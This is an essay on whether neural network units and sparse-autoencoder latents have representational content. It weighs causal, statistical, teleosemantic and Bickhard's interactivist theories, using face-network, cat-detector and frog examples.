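# Do Neural Network Units Represent Latent Features? Conditional Activation and Latent Structure as Accounts of Content

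## Units, activations and what it means to represent

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple computing elements, called units or artificial neurons. It learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Researchers who study trained networks often say that a unit, or a pattern across many units, "represents" something, such as the age of a face, a curve in an image or the state of a board game. They mean that the activity is about that thing. What would make such a claim true is as much a philosophical question as a technical one, because a unit holds only a number, and a number is not about anything by itself.

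Philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to explain what makes activity represent something by looking at what causes it, what evolution or training selected it for, and how the rest of the system uses it. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) proposed another answer. On their view, a state has content when it stands for a hidden structure in the world that the system has to infer and can later discover it was wrong about.

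### From units to transformers

A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. It then puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The single number that comes out is the unit's activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a face. The last layer produces the output, such as the person's name, and the layers in between are the hidden layers. A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' activations. A layer of 500 units has a vector of 500 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, such as a lot of unit 12 plus a little of unit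 80 minus some of unit 301.

In a feedforward pass, the numbers travel from input to output once, without loops. The network is then a fixed mathematical function, so the same photograph produces the same activations every time. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error at the output. Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

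Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for the purpose. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector of numbers, its embedding, combined with information about where in the sequence the token stands. From then on every position in the text has its own vector, and each layer updates that vector in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other positions (in a language model, only from earlier ones). Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which is a small feedforward network, works on each position separately. With h for the vectors and ℓ for the number of the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

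h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

and leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The plus signs matter. No layer overwrites the vector, so after the last layer it equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added along the way. This running total is the residual stream. The name, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, comes from the fact that each layer adds to its input and does not replace it. A late layer can therefore pick up what a much earlier layer put there. At the end a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

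A "neuron" in a language model usually means one hidden unit inside an MLP. A "direction" often means a direction in the residual stream.

### One unit in a face network

Suppose a network processes photographs of faces, and one of its hidden units has a higher activation when the person is older. Does the unit represent age?

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) found units of this kind in a network trained on 2,100 face images. The network's encoder compresses a face into a short list of numbers, one for each unit, and its decoder redraws the face from that list. Training rewards accurate redrawing and pushes the numbers to vary independently. To see what a unit coded for, the researchers changed its value, held the others fixed, and looked at the faces the decoder drew. Changing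 some units altered the hairstyle, while changing others altered the apparent age or the smile.

The labels came from 300 people, who chose one of 17 options, including "none of the above", for each of 11 units. On average, 32.1% of the raters agreed on a label, against a chance level of 11.82%. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across units. This is good evidence that some of the units vary in a way people can name, but weak evidence about what the units represent, since a rater who sees a face grow older on the screen will pick "age" regardless of what the network is responding to.

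The age unit can be interpreted in at least three ways. It might represent age, meaning how long the person has lived. It might represent something that tends to come with age, such as wrinkliness or longer ear lobes, as Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suggest. Or it might represent nothing. A tree's girth also increases with its age, and nobody supposes that the girth represents anything. Old people in ordinary photographs have wrinkles, so a unit that correlates with age also correlates with wrinkles, and more photographs of the same sort will not settle which, if either, it represents.

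The network of Higgins and colleagues is also a favourable case, because its training encouraged each unit to represent one factor. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) studied a network whose only task was to tell people apart. Identity, gender and viewpoint all contributed to the response of every unit in its top layer, and the paper concludes that the code cannot be read from single units. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021), however, a single neuron predicted a facial attribute less than six percentage points worse than a whole layer did. The two findings are compatible, because a unit can predict one property well and still vary with several others. Predicting a property well is also not the same as having that property as content.

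### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

Philosophers of mind distinguish between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that represents, and the content is what it represents, such as an object, a property or a state of affairs. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the face network, the vehicle is the activation of one unit, and age and wrinkles are rival candidates for its content.

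In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do, distinguish what a model represents from which parts of the model do the representing. A researcher could know which unit matters without knowing whether it represents age, or be sure that a model keeps track of age without knowing where.

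Researchers use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for things in the world, which makes the two easy to confuse. In an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network. In the same paper, they wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues in 2022 mostly used the word for things in the world, such as the colour red and a dog's snout, but they also described features as directions in activation space.

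Later authors define "feature" in different ways. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses it for a concept that the model operates on, and has another word for the internal direction that may encode that concept. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using one interpretability tool to discover unknown patterns, does the reverse, calling the activation of a single unit a "feature" and the property of the input a "concept". For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects whether the model expresses it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for the pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction, and "feature activation" for how strongly the pattern is present. Even people who agree that features are internal disagree about what they are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*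 (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and parts of circuits, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Any of these conventions is workable, but readers who interpret one paper using another's convention can mistake a finding about a direction in activation space for a finding about the world.

### Information, usability and use

"Representation" has a loose sense and a strict one. In machine learning, it often means any intermediate activation pattern. Williams and colleagues reserve the word for internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, offers a finer scale based on four aspects of representation that can occur separately.

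A state carries information about something when it statistically depends on that thing. The information is useful when it bears on the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for food, but becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. The information is in a usable format when later stages of processing can extract it. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to untangle them before it can extract it. The system uses the state when the state causally affects later processing.

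From these aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels of talk about representation.

At Level 1, which Baker and colleagues call representations as information, an internal state represents anything it depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious. The age unit then represents age, wrinkles and grey hair all at once. This broad definition lets researchers compare codes mathematically, for example by asking whether a layer keeps everything relevant to a task and discards the rest, without first settling what representation really is. But Level 1 cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so Level 1 gives no grounds for saying that they misrepresent it. Level 1 also cannot pick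 out one content among many, or explain how a state could represent imagined things, since no state can depend on them. It is also too broad, because it would count a heart rate as representing excitement.

Level 2 adds that the information must be useful, or in a usable format, or both. The typical experiment trains a simple decoder, often one that computes only a weighted sum, to read some property off the activations. Level 2 can explain the purpose of a network's successive layers, which never add information about the input but can make it easier to extract. It also allows for mistakes. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet, and a brain area that responds to both would, at Level 1, represent "face or outlet" (a case of the disjunction problem, which troubles causal theories of content). At Level 2, if the task is to recognise other people, the response to the outlet is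 an error. But this standard comes from outside the system, because a researcher chose the task and the decoder, and another researcher could choose differently. A state can also pass every decoding test without the system using it.

Level 3 requires that the system actually use the state, so testing for it requires intervention. Neuroscientists regard the brain region MT as representing the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes a monkey's judgements of direction. Such evidence supports claims about how a system does something, whereas Level 2 explains only how it might. It also lets researchers trace a particular error to the state that produced it. The drawback is that Level 3 excludes states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but does not yet understand.

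Knowing what a unit causes does not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still dispute whether its activity means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". Similarly, when Higgins and colleagues changed the value of the face network's age unit, the decoder drew an older face. This shows that the decoder uses the value, but leaves open whether it uses it as a sign of age or as an instruction about skin.

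Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they insist that each suits its own kind of research. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they ran an informal poll in which visitors to their poster marked the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some visitors thought at a higher level than they published, and none reported the opposite. The sample was small and included only people who stopped at the poster, but the result suggests some caution when reading "represents" in a paper, because the author may mean more by it than the experiment tested.

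### Latent structures and "latents"

"Latent" has changed meaning in much the same way as "feature". In plain English it means hidden. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya call something latent if it is not completely apparent, at least not all the time. Their main example is salt, which looks white, tastes salty, makes people thirsty in excess, and preserves meat. No single encounter reveals all of this, so a brain has to infer that salt is there from whichever effects it observes. A latent structure, in this sense, is something in the world that a system never observes completely and has to infer from its partial effects. A person's age is another example, because a photograph shows skin and hair but not a date of birth.

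A related idea in statistics is the latent variable, an unobserved variable in a model that explains patterns among the observed ones. It is part of the model and may or may not correspond to anything in the world.

Machine learning researchers also use "latent" for parts of the network itself. Higgins and colleagues write of "latent factors, such as gender or age", which are facts about faces, and of "latent units", which are parts of their program. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a layer's "latent space", which has one dimension for every neuron in the layer. These units and spaces are not hidden from observation, since anyone with access to the network can read every activation exactly.

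A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the network under study as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a "latent", which the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines as a learned feature of the autoencoder "rather than a feature of the data". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. It re-encodes a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions using 34 million latents, of which about 100 are active at any moment. Just over half of London's boroughs seem to have their own latent.

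Each of those 34 million latents is a candidate vehicle of representation, while a latent structure is a candidate content, and the two need not correspond. A latent that is active whenever the word "blue" appears in the text responds to something directly observable. A hidden cause that the model does track might be spread over dozens of latents, or no latent might correspond to it.

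## Content from causes, correlations and training

The simplest account of content is that a unit represents whatever makes it fire. Neuroscientists who study early vision often assume roughly this. They take a cell to represent the stimulus most likely to drive it strongly, as Artiga and Sebastián note in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a critique of theories that explain content by statistical dependence. Anyone with a set of images and access to a network can apply the same rule to its units. But even if a feature reliably makes a unit fire, the unit's firing may not reliably indicate that the feature is present.

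### What a firing indicates

Suppose a unit in an image network fires (its activation rises above some threshold) on 90% of the images that contain a cat and 5% of the rest, and that 10% of all the images contain a cat. A researcher who shows the network cats and records how often the unit fires is measuring P(fires | cat), the probability that the unit fires given that the image contains a cat, which is 0.9. The network's later layers receive the unit's activation but not the image, so the relevant probability for them is P(cat | fires), which is 2/3.

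Out of 1,000 images, 100 contain cats, and the unit fires on 90 of those. It also fires on 45 of the other 900. That makes 135 firings, of which 90 accompany a cat:

P(cat | fires) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

One in three firings is a false alarm. If only 1% of the images contained cats, P(cat | fires) would drop to about 0.15, even though the unit itself would be unchanged. The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith calls P(fires | cat) the observer's perspective and P(cat | fires) the animal's perspective, and complains that neuroscientists rely too much on the observer's.

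### Smoke, dominoes and the disjunction problem

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use the example of smoke to show that an effect does not necessarily represent its cause. Smoke accompanies fire more reliably than this unit accompanies cats, yet nobody thinks that smoke represents fire. They argue that it is still not enough if the effect also influences the rest of the system. In a row of falling dominoes, the fall of the second tile indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third, but it does not represent the first tile to the third. The fall of the second tile is enough to explain why the third fell. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya conclude that a state can represent something only if the state can occur without that thing, because otherwise the explanation does not need to mention the thing represented.

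A hidden unit in a feedforward network resembles a domino because its activation follows from the layer before and affects only later layers. If that were enough to show that the unit represents nothing, the same argument would threaten to rule out representation everywhere, since a signal in a brain can also be traced from cell to cell by mentioning only neighbouring cells. A network's output, unlike a domino's fall, can be right or wrong. The chain of activations explains why a network produced the output "cat", but explaining why it is so often right about cats requires mentioning cats.

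A state can be right only if it could also be wrong. On the simple causal account, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that is usually caused by dogs but also by a horse in poor light. The list of causes doesn't determine whether the state means "dog", which makes the horse a mistake, or "dog or horse in poor light", which doesn't. Nor does it determine how far back along the causal chain to look, since the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina are also causes. The cat unit's 45 false alarms are false only if the unit means "cat"; if it means "cat or one of those other things", it performed perfectly.

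Fred Dretske's early theory (1981) set a much stricter standard. A state R carries information about S only if, given certain background conditions, P(S | R) = 1, and S would not be certain without R. Artiga and Sebastián describe two problems with basing content on information in this sense. Hardly anything in nature makes anything else certain, and a state that can represent only what is actually there can never misrepresent. Dretske tried to confine the strict requirement to a learning period, after which errors could occur, but most critics think the same difficulties return within that period. In artificial networks, for example, errors drive training, so a unit will have fired on wrong images throughout the period that was supposed to fix its content.

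Seeing a face in an electrical outlet raises the same problem. Baker and colleagues can count the response to the outlet as an error only by assuming a task or a decoder, which a researcher has to choose. In a theory of content, the standard for error has to come from facts about the system.

### Content as the best statistical match

Eliasmith, in a doctoral dissertation of 2000, and Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, gave up Dretske's demand for certainty and compared probabilities instead. On their view, a state represents the thing with which it shares the most information across all conditions. For a state R and a feature S, the information they share is the logarithm of P(R | S) / P(R), which measures how much more often the state occurs when the feature is present than it does overall. The cat unit fires on 13.5% of all images and on 90% of cats, so a cat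 makes it about 6.7 times as likely to fire. Artiga and Sebastián put the theory as a pair of conditions, both of which must hold for R to represent S:

P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other feature S′

P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other state R′

The upper line compares features, and requires cats to activate the unit more reliably than foxes or cushions do. The lower line compares states. A brain might have a state for mammals that dogs happen to trigger more reliably than any other mammal does. That state still does not represent dogs if the brain also has a more specific state whose occurrence makes the presence of a dog more probable than the mammal state does.

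This allows for mistakes. In *Chapter 8*, a commentary on Jakob Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*, Kiefer gives the example of someone who mistakes a dog in a field at night for a sheep. The person's "sheep" state shares the most information with sheep across all conditions but with the dog on this occasion, and misrepresentation is this kind of mismatch.

Rare features seem to pose no problem for the theory. When cats appear in 1% of the images, about 85% of the firings are false alarms, but a cat is still far more likely than anything else to make the unit fire. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, a later defence of the theory, Usher (2004) makes the same point about a vulnerable animal whose "danger" state is usually a false alarm. The state still represents danger, which seems right.

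The result depends on how one measures "most information". The ratio above is highest for whatever triggers the unit most reliably, even if that feature is very narrow. If the unit fires on 99% of tabbies seen from the front, then "tabby seen from the front" scores higher than "cat". Averaging over all images, including those where the feature is absent or the unit is silent, can avoid this. If front-facing tabbies make up 2% of the images, the unit carries on average about 0.27 bits of information about cats and only 0.06 about front-facing tabbies. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) But averaging gives rare features low scores. If half the images in the earlier collection with 1% cats show indoor scenes, including all the cats and all the false alarms, the unit carries about 0.03 bits about cats and 0.06 bits about being indoors. By this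 measure, it would represent indoor scenes, although it stays silent for 88% of them. The philosopher Robert Rupert restricts the candidates to natural kinds, which would exclude front-facing tabbies. Artiga and Sebastián object that this also excludes things that brains do represent.

Confounded features are a worse problem for the theory. Suppose the unit really responds to a fur texture that appears in 95% of the cat images and 4% of the others, and that it fires on 95% of images with the texture and 1% of those without. It would then fire at almost exactly the earlier rates of 90% for cats and 5% for non-cats, so a researcher who had labelled only the cats would not notice the texture's role. But the texture matches the unit better than cats do by either measure, and about 93% of firings occur on images with the texture, compared with 68% on images of cats. The theory therefore implies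 that the unit represents the texture.

Perhaps it does, but the same reasoning can always be taken further. A feedforward network's input completely determines each activation, so some property of the input always matches a unit's activity perfectly, if only the property of being an input that makes that unit fire. No property of things in the world can match it better. Under this theory, a unit in the face network of Higgins and colleagues will represent wrinkles rather than age, and some arrangement of pixels rather than wrinkles.

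Philosophers had noticed the same problem in brains. As Kiefer explains, every link in a causal chain adds noise, so a state carries more information about its nearby causes than about distant ones, and most of all about other states inside the head. Eliasmith replies by excluding any match that the system's own computations can explain. Artiga and Sebastián answer that many philosophers define computations in terms of representations, which would make the reply circular. Eliasmith's exclusion also fails to rule out external candidates such as patterns of light, and it wrongly excludes states that do represent other states of the brain or body. Hohwy, in a reply to Kiefer, suggests that a state deep in a hierarchy might follow a steady hidden cause more closely than it follows the rapidly changing signals at the senses. That is plausible for any one signal, since no single pixel matches the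 age unit as well as wrinkles do, but it is not true of all the pixels together.

Redundancy is another problem. Artiga and Sebastián point out that only one state can satisfy P(S | R) > P(S | R′), yet the visual and auditory systems may both represent the path of the same moving object. The problem is even starker in networks, where copying a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the network's function unchanged. The copies are tied, so the theory implies that neither represents anything. Allowing ties would fix this, but doing the same for features would turn some systematic confusions into ambiguous meanings. Smoke also remains a problem, because the theory specifies what a representation represents but not which states are representations.

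The most instructive counterexample involves droneflies, harmless insects that look like honeybees. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a predator whose warning state occurs for 60% of the bees and 60% of the droneflies it meets, in a place where droneflies outnumber bees by six to four. Neither insect triggers the state better than the other, so the theory gives no basis for saying that it represents bees. If bees evolved to look a little less typical, the state would, on the theory, represent droneflies. Yet the predator's caution makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous". Artiga and Sebastián's further objection, that "killing some bees" could change the content of an animal's state, does not apply here, because both rates stay at 60% however many bees die. The problem for the theory is that statistics about what triggers a state cannot distinguish a thing from a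 perfect imitation of it, whether the imitation is a dronefly or an outlet.

### Content as what selection or training favoured

Teleosemantics, the approach of Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and the later Dretske, explains a state's content by its history. On this view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and its function depends on what earlier states of the same type did that explains why the system still has them. Predators avoid droneflies because bees sting. Their warning state persisted because it sometimes kept predators away from bees. Firing at droneflies did nothing to preserve it, so a warning about a dronefly is an error even if most warnings are errors. The same reasoning applies to the outlet, and it replaces the researcher's choice of task with a fact about history.

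Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's cells represent flies or moving dots. If nearly every small dark moving thing around the ancestors of today's frogs was a fly, then frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at moving dots ate equally well. Neander's answer, which Usher reviews, is that selection favours the property that causes the benefit, and the frogs were fed because their prey were flies, not because they were dark dots. Nicholas Agar objected that being a fly is incidental too, since the nutrients fed the frogs. Usher adds that if a frog could tell flies from mosquitoes but ate both, this reasoning would give its states for flies and mosquitoes the same content.

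Artificial networks have no ancestors, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that they do not need them. Landau and Keren explain that, for Shea, functions can also come from learning or design, provided that internal states play reliable roles in successful behaviour. Shea calls these task functions. In a classifier it is possible to write down how training supplies one. Take a unit in the last hidden layer, with activation a and a weight w to the "cat" output. In a standard classifier, each training image changes the weight as follows:

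w ← w + η · a · (y − p)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to "cat", y is 1 if the label is "cat" and 0 otherwise, and η is a small constant. The weight rises when the unit is active on an image labelled "cat" and falls when it is active on a fox. After many images, the weight will be strongly positive only if the unit's activity has tended to correlate with the label. For units in earlier layers, the training algorithm passes a share of the error backwards, with similar effects. So the unit influences the output as it does because of its past relation to cats, much as the warning state persists because of its past relation to bees.

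This gives a different result from the statistical theory. In the fur texture example, the unit matched the texture best. But whenever it fired on the texture without a cat, it pushed the network towards a wrong answer, and training reduced its influence. Those firings count as errors, so the unit's function is arguably to indicate cats. This depends on the training set, however. If every image with the texture had shown a cat, the training history would be the same for both contents, and Fodor's objection would still apply. Training also responds to labels rather than cats, so if the people labelling the images had called lynxes "cat", firing on a lynx would count as a success.

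If the age unit has a function, its training history suggests that the function is to indicate how old a face looks rather than how old the person is. The face network was trained to reconstruct photographs, and its training data included no dates of birth. A unit value that led the decoder to draw wrinkles where the photograph had them reduced the error, whatever the person's age.

Another question is whether the function belongs to each unit or to the whole network. The philosopher Dan Ryder's SINBAD model describes how cells in the cortex might learn to respond to the hidden sources of correlations. Ryder argued that evolution gave such cells the function of making predictions, and that this fixes what each one represents. Usher objects that a cell could just as well have ended up responding to something else, depending on its random initial connections, and still have made predictions,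 so this general function does not explain the cell's particular content. The objection also applies to a network that starts from random weights, because training selects for low error in the whole network, and which unit ends up responding to cats is largely luck. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that once a unit has started to respond to cats, training keeps it because of that, but this is a claim about the history of one unit and would need to be checked.

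Retraining raises a further problem. Usher describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort animals into one set of categories and then into another. Some prefrontal cells that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals. Usher argues that if history fixes content, these cells should still represent cats. One could reply that only the most recent training counts, but Usher thinks this concedes that content depends on what the cell does now. That doesn't seem to follow, because the most recent training is still history. But a theory based on training does have to specify which training matters, and developers routinely train language models in several stages with different goals.

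### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to making content depend on the past. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical duplicate of a person. Swampman walks and talks like the original but has no evolutionary past and never learned anything. Classical teleosemantics implies that Swampman's brain states represent nothing.

The network equivalent of Swampman would be a classifier whose randomly generated weights happened to match those of a trained one exactly. The two networks would have identical activations for every image, so no experiment on those activations could tell them apart, but if content depends on training, only the trained network would represent cats. Usher finds this kind of result unacceptable, and prefers the statistical theory partly because it gives Swampman the same contents as anyone else with the same ability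 to categorize things. Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing at first, but thinks his states acquire content once he interacts with the world and learning from feedback makes successful patterns stable. An accidental network with fixed weights could not acquire content this way because it would never learn. However, if people kept it because it classified cats well, their choice might give it a function by design.

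Intuitions about a case as strange as Swampman are weak evidence, so they do not refute teleosemantics. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, following Mark Bickhard, object more directly that a history outside the system can have no causal effect within it. Swampman does show how much these theories make content depend on facts outside the network. If they are right, a researcher with full access to the weights and activations, but no record of the training, could not always work out what a unit represents.

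### What next-token training selects for

Language models have a training record, but it is hard to infer a function from it. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual token. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that this stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. Whether a continuation makes sense or is true matters only insofar as it affects what people write. For example, if a text begins "Humans use only ten percent of their", the next word is very probably "brains". A unit that helped to predict that word has done what training selected it to do, even though the claim is false.

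A unit that is active in passages about London could have the function of indicating London, because facts about the city shape what people write about it, and tracking those facts lowers the error. Or its function could be to indicate a kind of text in which "Thames" and "Westminster" are likely to occur. During pre-training, any activity that helped with one helped equally with the other. This is the same problem as the frog's, with words in place of dots. Neander's reply favours the second, less ambitious reading here, because only the words played a causal role in training.

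Fine-tuning may change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The 2025 paper argues that this selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, and that a fine-tuned model can therefore acquire tasks that include giving true answers. The argument is reasonable for the model's answers as a whole but weaker for individual units, most of which took shape during pre-training. It is also limited by the fact that raters can reward only what seems true to them.

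Landau and Keren apply these old arguments to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis starts from the observation that networks with different designs and training data become more alike internally as they grow. To measure this, researchers give two networks the same inputs and check whether pairs of inputs that are similar for one network are also similar for the other. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks converge because they are all approximating a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that such comparisons cannot solve the disjunction problem. Two face networks could match perfectly whether both follow age or both follow wrinkles.

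Gröger and colleagues proved in a 2026 study that the number of accidental correlations available grows with model size. When they corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, though some local similarity remained. This weakens the evidence for convergence, but the philosophical objection would stand even if the convergence were complete.

Landau and Keren instead want research that identifies the vehicles inside a model, traces how later parts of the model use them, and explains how they contribute to success and failure at a task. Interpretability researchers can already try to trace how a model uses a state. Deciding what counts as failure is harder when the only task is to predict the next word.

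## Errors that the system itself can detect

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, thinks that theories of content based on causes, selection or training share a flaw. Even where they allow a state to be wrong, they give the animal or machine no way to find out. In his alternative, interactivism, a system represents its surroundings by anticipating how its interactions with them will go. When an interaction goes differently, the system can register the failure without an outside observer.

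### Bickhard's argument

The argument starts from the premise that content is normative, meaning that a state with content can be right or wrong. Dretske, Millikan and Eliasmith would agree. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, adds that the system itself must be able to detect the error. Otherwise the state could be neither right nor wrong for the system, and would represent something only to somebody else, as a thermometer reading represents the temperature to the person who looks at it. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) allows this detection to be fallible and only occasional. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya adopt the requirement and give the example of someone who mistakes a rope for a snake. The person's state means "snake", and not "snake or rope", because the person could at least in principle discover the mistake.

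Bickhard argues that a history of selection cannot supply this kind of standard because it lies outside the system. Suppose a pebble triggers the state that flies normally trigger in a frog. According to teleosemantics, the state is false because it was selected for helping earlier frogs catch flies. But the frog knows nothing about earlier frogs, so it cannot use this fact to detect its mistake, and the fact does not affect what the frog does. Bickhard also borrows Millikan's counterpart to Swampman, a lion that springs into existence as an exact copy of one in the zoo. On a historical theory, the new lion's heart has no function, although it pumps blood just as the original's does. In actual evolution too, when an organ first does something useful, selection has not yet favoured it for doing so, and on a historical theory this is not yet the organ's function.

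A biologist could detect the error by comparing the pebble with what earlier frogs ate, but the error would then exist for the biologist, who must already be able to represent pebbles, flies and frogs. Bickhard compares this to a detector in a mine that counts neutrinos from the sun. The count carries information about nuclear fusion, but it represents fusion only to physicists who already know how neutrinos relate to fusion. If the biologist's own states also got their content from an observer, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

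Bickhard concludes that the standard must come from the system's own organisation. The system's anticipations are the part of that organisation that can turn out false.

### What an anticipation is

Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* gives the example of an animal that hears a sound and knows where it came from. The animal does not know the angle in degrees or radians, since it has never learned either unit. On Bickhard's view, its knowledge might consist in expecting that a certain eye movement would centre the source in its vision. If the animal makes that movement and the source is not there, the expectation has failed.

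Bickhard describes the general case in terms borrowed from computing. A frog with a fly in reach can flick its tongue, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it had better jump into the water. To choose, it needs some way of marking which interactions are possible before it starts any of them. The mark can be a pointer to the part of the system that would carry out the interaction, much as a program can refer to a subroutine without running it. The frog also needs to mark how each interaction might end. So an anticipation pairs an interaction i with a set O of outcomes:

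if i runs now, it will end in one of the states in O

The anticipation fails if i runs and ends in a state outside O. Because the states in O are states of the system itself, the system can detect a failure without independent access to the outside world.

The frog's anticipation is correct only if its surroundings meet the conditions under which a tongue flick leads to the expected result. The anticipation presupposes these conditions without describing them, and Bickhard takes this presupposition to be the basic form of representation. On his account, the frog therefore represents an opportunity for tongue-flicking and eating rather than a fly.

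Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, Bickhard proposes that representing an object, in its simplest form, is having a web of anticipations about how one can interact with it. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, drop it or chew it, and each of these actions leaves the others available. The web remains when the child puts the block in a toy box, because opening the box makes all these actions possible again, but not when somebody burns the block.

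For Bickhard, a state that responds selectively to something does not thereby represent it. If a frog's visual processing ends in state A when a fly is present and in state B when none is, the two states only sort environments into kinds. State A gains content when it sets up an anticipation about eating. Bickhard holds that trained neural networks only sort. An interactive system needs sorters, but a sorter represents nothing for itself. On this view, the face network's age unit would at most help some larger system form anticipations about people.

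Bickhard argues that a system that cannot detect its errors cannot use them to change itself, so any apparent learning must come from what somebody, or evolution, built in. This is convincing for an individual that learns from its mistakes, but it is not true of every process that improves behaviour. A population can adapt even if none of its members ever detects a mistake. The computer scientist Donald Perlis, in *Intentionality and Defaults*, observes that bacteria survive in sufficient numbers without having to deal with the failures of their fixed responses, whereas people suppose that some of their own beliefs are wrong and correct them.

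Artificial networks are hard to classify because training uses an error signal, but people supply the labels and a separate algorithm computes the error. If the algorithm counts as part of the system, the system detects errors during training but usually not afterward. If it does not, the network learned without detecting any errors itself, and Bickhard would have to call the result designed.

### Does the standard have to act in the present?

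Bickhard is right that the two lions behave identically, but a historical fact can explain something without acting now. A burn on a tourist's shoulders is a sunburn because the sun caused it, even though a lamp could have left an identical burn. Sunburn is still real, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the tourist got burnt. Similarly, a network's weights explain why a unit fires on a particular image, while its training explains why it has a unit with those weights.

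Bickhard accepts that history explains where a system came from, but denies that it can constitute any of the system's present properties. The main question is whether content must affect what the system does next. When someone runs from a rope, we naturally explain this by saying that they took it for a snake, and that explanation seems to be about their state at the time. A defender of teleosemantics can say that the present state caused the running and that history makes it a state about snakes. This is coherent, but it means that Swampman could run from the rope without taking it for anything.

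The regress of observers is a weaker argument against historical theories than Bickhard suggests. A biologist may be needed to discover why a frog's state persisted, but the state persisted without one. The regress does threaten theories that make content depend on interpretation. Bickhard reads Dretske's later work this way, because there a state's content belongs to the best explanation of an animal's behaviour, and an explanation requires someone to give it. Against Millikan, the regress argument works only if the standard has to be available to the system itself, which is the claim in dispute.

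### The frog that never finds out

*Representation and rationality* notes that, if Fodor is right, frogs may be unable to detect when they have snapped at the wrong thing. People can detect their errors, as Macbeth does when he reaches for a dagger and finds nothing there. But a frog that swallows a pebble seems to have made a mistake even if it never finds out.

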